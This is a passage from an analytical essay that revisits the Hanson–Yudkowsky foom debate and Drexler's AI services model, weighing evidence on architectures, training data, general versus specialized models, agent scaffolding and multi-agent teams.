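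This is more than the factor of 100 at the top of Hanson's range. On a logarithmic scale, it accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. Most of the other changes they tested gave less than a factor of two each, which is the kind of progress Hanson expected.

Hanson may still have been right about what he saw as a programmer. At the smallest scale in the study, everything the researchers tested, including the Transformer, gave a combined gain of a factor of 7.9. The computers he used in the 1980s and early 1990s were far less powerful than even that scale requires, so an architecture that helps mainly at large scale would not have stood out.

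The factor of 352 is uncertain because it depends on extending the curves far beyond the models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. They also note that researchers have put little work into scaling up LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. The Transformer did not suddenly put one project far ahead of the rest, which was the danger Hanson was discussing. Google researchers published it in 2017, and other developers adopted it. A small project would have gained least from it, since the benefit grows with computing power.

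Once developers had settled on Transformers, improvements in training data seem to have mattered more than improvements in design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and measured their performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

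| Change | Scale | Gain | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | Leading models of 2023 | 352× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | Leading models of 2023 | 3.7× | Gundlach and colleagues |
| Transformer recipes, 2019 to 2025 | Small models | 3.7× | Patel and Han |
| Training text, 2019 to 2025 | Small models | 12.0× | Patel and Han |

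Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from carefully filtered text, and that many design changes were valuable mainly because they made bigger training runs possible. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that most software progress may come from better data and a few changes that matter more at larger scales. Hanson was probably wrong that no choice of architecture makes a huge difference, though his claim fits the years after 2017 much better.

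### Training data for particular skills

Producing some of the newer training data looks a lot like the work Hanson expected. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that AI companies improve models by paying doctors, PhDs and other experts to write questions, answers and reasoning aimed at particular abilities. The companies also pay for practice environments, such as exact copies of the Airbnb and Amazon websites. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers tried to turn experts' knowledge into explicit rules. His main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same architecture as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He says he relies on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence.

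Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, discussed the argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. If models were about to learn on the job as people do, he wrote, there would be little point in training them beforehand to use Excel or a web browser. He described a dinner where a biologist mentioned having to decide whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher said a model could easily learn this. Patel thought this missed the point, since every laboratory prepares its slides differently, and human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job.

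One reply is that skills transfer. A commenter on Patel's essay suggested that training in enough different environments might produce agents that can work out new situations, just as training on enough text produced general knowledge of the world. A commenter on Millidge's post left this question open, partly because companies say little about their training data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. It concludes that data shortages would slow rapid progress but not prevent it.

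The companies' spending can't settle the question, because even if a model could learn Excel on the job, it would be cheaper to teach it once and copy the result to every user. Patel accepts this for common tools but objects that many skills are specific to one company. The spending does show that broad ability still takes a great deal of separate work on particular skills, which supports Hanson's view. But all that work goes into training one model, and the experts mostly supply examples, whereas Lenat's team had to write out Cyc's knowledge explicitly.

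### The published verdicts

Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 had settled the argument in his favor. In a 2021 discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said that "Robin did not think something like GPT-3 should exist", and that Hanson had expected systems to need training in many specific domains that didn't generalize. That description is only partly fair to Hanson, since a module that serves many jobs does generalize to some extent. But Hanson had also dismissed feeding raw data into the right architecture as fantasy, and GPT-3 was built in close to that way. Yudkowsky added that GPT-3 was simpler and more general than even he had argued for.

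*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review on the forum LessWrong, reread the debate to compare how surprised each man's readers would have been by later developments in AI. It favored Yudkowsky on Cyc and on whether AI would arrive before computer emulations of human brains. It favored Hanson on the importance of computing power and on how easily AI projects would share content and improvements. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's.

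The reviewer found it much harder to say who had been right about simple, general architectures. Yudkowsky recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a "Car Design Cortex", but the reviewer searched the text for the relevant words and couldn't find the argument. Yudkowsky had clearly predicted that human-level AI would be broad, but not that its design would be simple. The review leaned towards Hanson's view that progress comes from many small improvements rather than a few big insights. Later measurements by Gundlach and colleagues weaken that judgment, because a single change of architecture accounts for most of the gain they found.

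Several commenters disagreed with the review. One said Yudkowsky had an "obvious advantage" on very general architectures, and Hanson an equally obvious one on computing power and large projects that sell their output to the world. Another thought Hanson's view implied that deep learning couldn't work at all, and cited his praise for Cyc. A third objected to the finding about shared content because developers mostly train new language models from scratch. The first commenter seems about right. Yudkowsky may not have predicted a simple design, but someone who believed him would have been less surprised by one system with GPT-3's range.

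Hanson continued to argue that foom was unlikely, including in his 2022 post *Foom Update*. He can hold that view consistently even if he was wrong about GPT-3. If the best systems need enormous computing power and a large share of everything people have written, a small project has little chance of getting ahead of the rest of the world, however general its model is.

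## Specialized systems and agents built around general models

General models could take over the work of the many separate firms that Hanson expected to provide AI services, or they could give those firms something to build on.

### Drexler's services model

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggested thinking about AI in terms of the tasks it does for people, rather than as a mind. He called these tasks services, and they include driving a car, designing a spacecraft, proving a theorem and developing new services. When a customer needs something that no existing system can do, the development services define the job, build and test a system for it, and improve it in use. Drexler called the whole collection "comprehensive AI services", with "comprehensive" meant as the equivalent of "general" in "artificial general intelligence". Together the services could do anything, though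 no single system would need every ability.

He also described how the collection could look like one system from outside. A program represents each request and each service as a vector, a long list of numbers, and chooses the service whose vector points in the most similar direction. For a request q and a service k, the usual measure is

cos(q, k) = (q · k) / (|q| |k|)

which is 1 when the two point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A request to translate a contract would land close to the translation and legal services. If nothing was close enough, the program could pass the request to a development service.

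Drexler saw little to gain from merging everything into one system. People learn organic chemistry and financial management separately because neither helps much with the other, and he expected the same to hold for machines. He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalize across all human knowledge. In a review of Drexler's report, the blogger Scott Alexander explained that, on this view, a service built for presidential campaigns would be as useless for rocket design as Photoshop is for spreadsheets.

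This part of the model has held up poorly, because chemistry and finance both require reading, arithmetic, logic and following instructions, and a language model learns these once for both. But Drexler also expected neural networks to use conventional software for physics, symbolic mathematics and similar work, as people do, and modern agents do this.

### Make or buy

Hanson responded to Drexler in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019). His own case against foom was about whether innovation is lumpy, meaning that a few discoveries bring most of the progress, while Drexler's was about whether tasks are lumpy, meaning that splitting them among separate services would be inefficient.

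Economists have written a lot about the same problem in firms, which they call "make versus buy". A firm does better to make something itself if the work needs close coordination with its main decisions, or if it can't easily write a useful contract with an outside supplier. Otherwise, buying is usually more efficient. An airline might set its own fares but buy its meals from a caterer. Marx and Engels expected unregulated firms to become huge. Hanson thought these forces explained why most scholars don't expect that, and he saw no reason to ignore those forces when thinking about AI.

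He was answering several critics. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed that separate services would come first, because they need less computing power, but expected a single system to beat them at most tasks eventually. In computer vision and language processing, systems that learned a whole job from input to output had already overtaken systems engineers had divided into stages. Peter McCluskey, who also reviewed Drexler's report, noted that modularity makes ordinary software easier to develop but seems less important for machine learning. He was tempted to expect more vision and initiative from a unified agent, though he had little confidence in any of these extrapolations.

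Richard Ngo made the best version of the objection in *Comments on CAIS*. He argued that people use mostly the same mental faculties for most tasks, so combining services that need similar faculties is probably more efficient. He also pointed out that many tasks don't divide neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and kept revising it. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He accepted that general AI might be modular, but doubted that modules designed for people to understand could compete with ones a system had learned for itself.

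Hanson replied that even the best machine learning systems of 2019 had a lot of structure, and that systems with much broader scope would need a lot more. He thought the critics were repeating a beginner's error of overestimating how easy it is to build large software without much structure. He was probably right about the structure, given what researchers have since found inside language models. But this doesn't really answer Ngo, because separate firms can't sell parts that form together inside one model.

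The make-or-buy reasoning still works well for companies that use general models. A company that wants an AI to answer its customers can buy access to a model at a published price. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) recorded prices from $0.10 per million input tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 for Claude Opus 4.1. The company would normally write its own instructions and connect the model to its own records, because both depend on how it runs its business. But contracts for models aren't perfect. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model with another under the same name without telling anyone, which gives a cautious customer some reason to run its own model.

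### The cost of a general model

A simple calculation shows why so many firms build on a general model. Suppose it costs s to build a specialist for one task, F to train a general model, and a to adapt that model to each task. For n tasks, the specialists cost n·s and the general route costs F + n·a. If a is less than s, the general route is cheaper when

n > F / (s − a)

With invented figures of s = $1,000 billion and F = $999 billion, the two routes break even at one task if adaptation costs $1 billion per task, and at about ten tasks if it costs $900 billion.

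| Number of tasks | Separate specialists | General model, a = $1 billion | General model, a = $900 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1.90 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.01 trillion | $10.00 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.10 trillion | $91.00 trillion |

The result depends mostly on a, the cost of adapting the general model to each task. For 100 tasks, the general model is nearly a hundred times cheaper when a is low, but it saves only 9% when a is high. For work that is mainly text, a prompt or a little fine-tuning is often enough, so a is low. It may be much higher where a job depends on unusual data or equipment.

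Low adaptation costs also make progress lumpier than Hanson expected. Nearly all the spending comes before the first task is automated, and then many tasks become cheap to automate at about the same time.

The calculation leaves out running costs, which can favor a specialist. Once somebody has trained a general model, its training cost no longer affects this choice. If each use of the general model costs r_g and each use of a smaller specialist costs r_s, building the specialist pays off after (s − a)/(r_g − r_s) uses. For example, if the specialist costs an extra $1 million to build and saves a tenth of a cent per use, it pays off after a billion uses, which a search engine could easily reach but a law firm never would.

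### Where specialists remain

The essay *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that leading language models outperform specialized systems at virtually everything AI can do well, with minor exceptions such as Go. Hurricane forecasting is a bigger exception. Google DeepMind's specialized weather model makes three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, according to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), Michael Lowry compared the model with the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts for the season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% five days ahead, and their strength about equally well.

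The hurricane model is good evidence that specialized models can remain valuable. It is weaker evidence for a market of separate firms, because Google DeepMind, which made it, also makes Gemini, a general model.

In protein design, general and specialized models work together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) describes experiments in which general models designed new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialized models helped supply the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and choose which candidates to test. In the laboratory, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to UA.News. Biologists had usually relied on specialized models for the design itself, so the general model took over part of that work and used other specialized models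 for the rest. This fits Hanson's picture of broad ability as a combination of tools quite well, although one of the tools was itself general.

### An agent's loop

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly and sees the results. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe one step of the loop roughly as follows:

cₜ = π(hₜ), oₜ = E(cₜ), hₜ₊₁ = f(hₜ, cₜ, oₜ)

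Here hₜ is the history so far, starting with the task. The model, π, reads it and chooses an action cₜ, usually a call to a tool. The environment E returns a result oₜ, and f adds the action and the result to the history.

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to move a flight from Monday to Tuesday:

1. The scaffolding, the ordinary software around the model, gives it the airline's rules, a list of tools and the passenger's message.
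2. The model writes a request to look up the booking.
3. The scaffolding runs that request on the database and adds the record to the history.
4. The model reads that the ticket allows changes for a fee, and asks for Tuesday's flights.
5. The scaffolding adds the list of flights, and the model offers the passenger two of them, with prices.
6. The passenger chooses one, and the model writes the command that changes the booking.

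The system's general ability comes from the model. The database holds facts that the model could not have learned in training, such as how many seats are free on Tuesday, but it can't interpret the passenger's message or apply the airline's rules. The scaffolding only passes text back and forth and runs commands. If a programmer replaced the database with a chess engine and the airline's rules with instructions for teaching chess, the same model could get the best move from the engine and explain it to a beginner. The engine would probably play much better chess than the model, but it couldn't help a passenger with a flight.

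Models still make many mistakes with their tools. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked flights with the wrong credit card. On two scientific benchmarks, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. But the loop lets an agent recover. Runs in which it corrected such an error were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed as runs in which it didn't.

### The model and its scaffolding

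If success depended mainly on the scaffolding, programmers would still be building broad ability piece by piece, as Hanson expected. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the scaffolding and the model separately.

Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 attempts. On two benchmarks, they compared scaffolding written for that kind of task with a generalist version that used the same tools and prompts for every task. The specialized scaffolding was better at reproducing research papers' results in 9 of 12 comparisons and at fixing software bugs in 11 of 12. The generalist version was cheaper in 20 of the 24. So specialization still helps, but here it consists of prompts and tools, which cost far less to make than a model.

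The differences can be very large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites later results from the same leaderboard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with the specialized bug-fixing scaffolding and 34% with the generalist version. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%. The paper treats this as evidence that scaffolding often matters more than the model, though it acknowledges that different teams built the public scaffolds with different budgets. A poor scaffold can ruin a good model's score, so these gaps don't show that the scaffold supplies the ability.

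Competent scaffolds often perform similarly. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a test of three models in three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. One scaffold gave the model only a command line, and the others added tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. With only three models compared, most of the variation came from differences between tasks and presumably from chance, so the low figure for the model doesn't show that the model hardly matters. Scaffolding had a clearer effect on token use. One model used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

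Better models also seem to need less elaborate scaffolding, at least for programming. In results collected by the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.6% in a rich programming environment and 76.8% in a scaffold of about 100 lines. Replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 within one scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%.

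The evidence is less clear outside programming. *Mingbird* (2026) cites Starace's comparison of five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test that combines web search with reasoning. In that comparison, changing the scaffold shifted a model's score by up to 28 percentage points. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a small test on customer-service tasks in which the largest change was 0.267, or only four of 15 tasks.

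Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed 29,923 runs from the leaderboard that Kapoor and colleagues had started. By then it covered 54 models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and 13 scaffolds. They could not tell whether models or scaffolds accounted for more of the overall variation. They also estimated how well one scaffold's ranking of the models would agree with another's. With many tasks, their measure approaches

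σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA)

where σ²_M is the variance from lasting differences between models and σ²_MA is the variance from how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. A value of 1 means that every scaffold gives the same ranking. The estimates ranged from 0.15 for a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 for reproducing research, with wide margins of error. The general model is therefore the part that makes an agent broad, but the software around it can still decide which model works best for a particular job.

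### One agent or several

Developers can also divide a task among several agents, which looks more like Drexler's collection of services. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. The agents in a team worked independently, reported to a coordinator, talked to one another directly, or combined the last two arrangements. Every configuration had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, so a team couldn't score higher just by using more computation.

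On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% above a single agent's score. On web browsing, agents that talked directly to each other scored 9.2% higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. Financial analysis divides fairly naturally into parts that agents can do at the same time. In planning, each agent needs to know what the others have done, and they have to fit that into messages while sharing a fixed budget. This is much like Ngo's difficulty with dividing up his essay.

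Teams also stopped helping, on average, once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while a coordinator that checked the work kept this to 4.4. Kim and colleagues used these patterns to predict the best arrangement for configurations they had held back, and were right 87% of the time. But their statistical model explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting how well that arrangement will perform.

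The case for teams of agents is weaker still when the work involves serving a customer. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports a preregistered test and concludes that the burden of proof lies with multi-agent designs. Division of labor helps with some tasks, as Hanson and Drexler would expect, but it isn't generally better than one capable agent with good tools.

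### Many products, few models

A team of agents may consist entirely of copies of one model with different instructions. Similarly, thousands of products, from legal assistants to homework tutors, can have separate owners, customers and brands while sending their requests to the same few models.

This matters for Drexler's hopes about safety, because he wanted independent systems to check one another's work. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in a design. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a given flaw only 0.1% of the time, but if they are copies that miss the same flaws, three are no better than one. Real products will fall in between, since they have different instructions, data and fine-tuning.

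Commenters on *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argued that these differences are large enough to make each copy a specialist. To do a job at a company, a model needs the company's documents and its users' preferences, which other copies may not be allowed to see. The essay's author replied that copies can share what they learn much more easily than people can, and that most jobs need little private context beyond who the clients and colleagues are and what they want. The commenters seem right about the products, because each firm has confidential records that rivals can't copy, but the ability to read those records still comes from the shared model.

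Research comparisons give a rough idea of how few developers supply that ability. The nine models that Kapoor and colleagues chose in 2025 came from four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Kim and colleagues used models from three. These counts don't measure market share, and they leave out many smaller developers because researchers tend to choose well-known models.

There can be many more sellers than developers. The three models in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* are all open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can download the parameters and offer the model as a service. This makes it harder for a developer to control the price, though it doesn't add another independently trained model. In 2019, Hanson suggested that people worried about large AI firms should oppose things that favor size, such as patent pools, the fixed costs of complying with regulation, and taxes on trade between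 firms but not within them. Removing these advantages might help smaller firms sell services, but it wouldn't do much about the cost of training a leading model.
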